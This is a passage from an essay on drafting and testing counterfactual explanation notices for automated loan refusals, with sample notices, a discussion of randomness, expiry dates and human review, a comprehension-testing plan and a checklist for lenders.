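> Saving more may not be the only way to get this loan, or the best way for you. You can tell us what else you could change and we will test it. You can also ask us to test facts that you cannot change, such as your age or sex.
>
> We ran these tests on 2 December 2026. If you apply again by 2 December 2027, we will use the same system. After that date, these figures may no longer apply, but you can ask us for a new test.
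>
> If you disagree with this decision, you can ask an employee to review it and send us anything you want them to consider. You can also complain to the data protection authority. The addresses are below.

The lender includes the counts because "usually" could mean 60% or 99%. The counts also show her that the system would occasionally approve the letter it has just refused, which is a fair reason to ask for a review. But they could tempt her to keep applying. With €6,000 in savings, two applications would give her about an 80% chance of at least one approval. The lender could reduce the role of luck by following the majority of several runs. Hiding the counts would be a poor remedy, because the decision would depend on luck just as much.

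The expiry date also needs care. The applicant has to save another €6,000, which takes a year at €500 a month and two years at €250. At the slower rate, the lender's promise expires when she has saved only half the money. She will also have been in her job longer than the 14 months in the tested letter when she reapplies, so the lender should test the letter she is likely to send in a year's time, with €8,000 in savings and 26 months in the job. A lender that rents its model can promise to keep the same system only if the supplier keeps that version available.

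An American lender would also have to add the principal reasons for the refusal, which may not include savings.

### A notice for someone who could not have changed the result

A person with a fixed prediction needs a different notice. In the example from Cheon and colleagues, the model uses only age and savings, and it refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. A 64-year-old with $80,000 in savings might receive this notice.

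> We have refused your loan application of 30 November 2026. A computer model made the decision from two facts: you are over 60, and you have savings of at least $60,000. If you tell us that either is wrong, we will decide again. **Nothing you could have changed would have altered this result.** We checked higher and lower savings, and the model refused the loan every time, so we ask you not to save more in the hope of getting this loan from us. **Your age made the difference.** We would have approved an applicant under 60 with the same savings. You can contest this decision. If you ask, an employee who is free to overrule the model will review your application. You can send evidence that the model did not use, such as your pension or your record of repaying other loans. You can also complain to the regulator and show them this notice. This result applies to the model we used on 30 November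 2026. If we replace it within the next year, we will check your application again and tell you whether the result has changed.

The lender would most like to leave out the sentence about age, which is the applicant's best ground for a complaint. Judging by Binns and colleagues' interviews, this notice will probably make the refusal seem less just, but that is no reason to soften the wording.

If the lender offers a review, its employees must be willing and able to overturn the model's decision. Otherwise the review is just another wasted step. An employee who looks at pensions and past repayments might recognise some of the older people who would have repaid, which the model can't do.

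A lender that has only sampled the possible changes should write "we tested 500 changes and none would have altered this result" rather than say that nothing would have. It should also send this kind of notice to someone who replies that she can't make any of the suggested changes. Those changes would alter the model's decision, but the result is just as fixed for someone who can't make them.

### Testing the wording

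Nobody has tested either notice. A lender could do so within the randomized trial that tests for gaming, by asking people with and without the notice what they expect to happen. For the savings notice, good questions would include these:

- What would happen if you applied with €5,000? (It could go either way.)
- What would happen with €8,000 and a new job? (The notice is not enough to tell.)
- What would happen with €8,000 in 2029? (The notice is not enough to tell.)
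- What do you plan to do next?

The test has to include "I can't tell" as a possible answer, because a good notice should also make readers aware of what they don't know. The lender should count confident mistakes separately from uncertain ones. With about 200 people in each group, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 64% in correct answers to a question.

The lender should then follow up for at least a year. It could record who reapplied, whether they had made the change they planned, and whether the result was what they expected. It should also record how many people corrected their data or asked for a review, because a notice that helps someone contest a decision may never lead to a second application.

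### A checklist for any notice

| What the lender should do | What goes wrong otherwise | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Give inputs that lead to refusal as well as inputs that lead to approval | Readers assume that close is good enough | An applicant just short of the figure is surprised by a second refusal |
| Run every stated change through the system that made the decision | The figures describe a surrogate or a language model's guess | The lender can't produce the test results, or a rerun contradicts them |
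| List what stayed the same | Readers make a change that undoes another | Someone reaches the target by changing jobs or borrowing, and the lender refuses her again |
| Mark chance results and untested values | A rough estimate looks like an exact threshold | The notice has one sharp figure, but identical letters get different answers |
| Offer more than one route and invite others | Readers follow advice that doesn't suit their lives | People spend longer than necessary on the suggested change, or give up |
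| Include facts that nobody can change | The range hides discrimination | Two people with the same listed facts get different results |
| Give the date, the version and how long the promise lasts | The lender replaces the model while the applicant is saving | She meets the target, and the lender replies that its rules have changed |
| Show the data used and explain how to get a review | The notice works only as advice | An applicant spots a mistake but has nowhere to report it |
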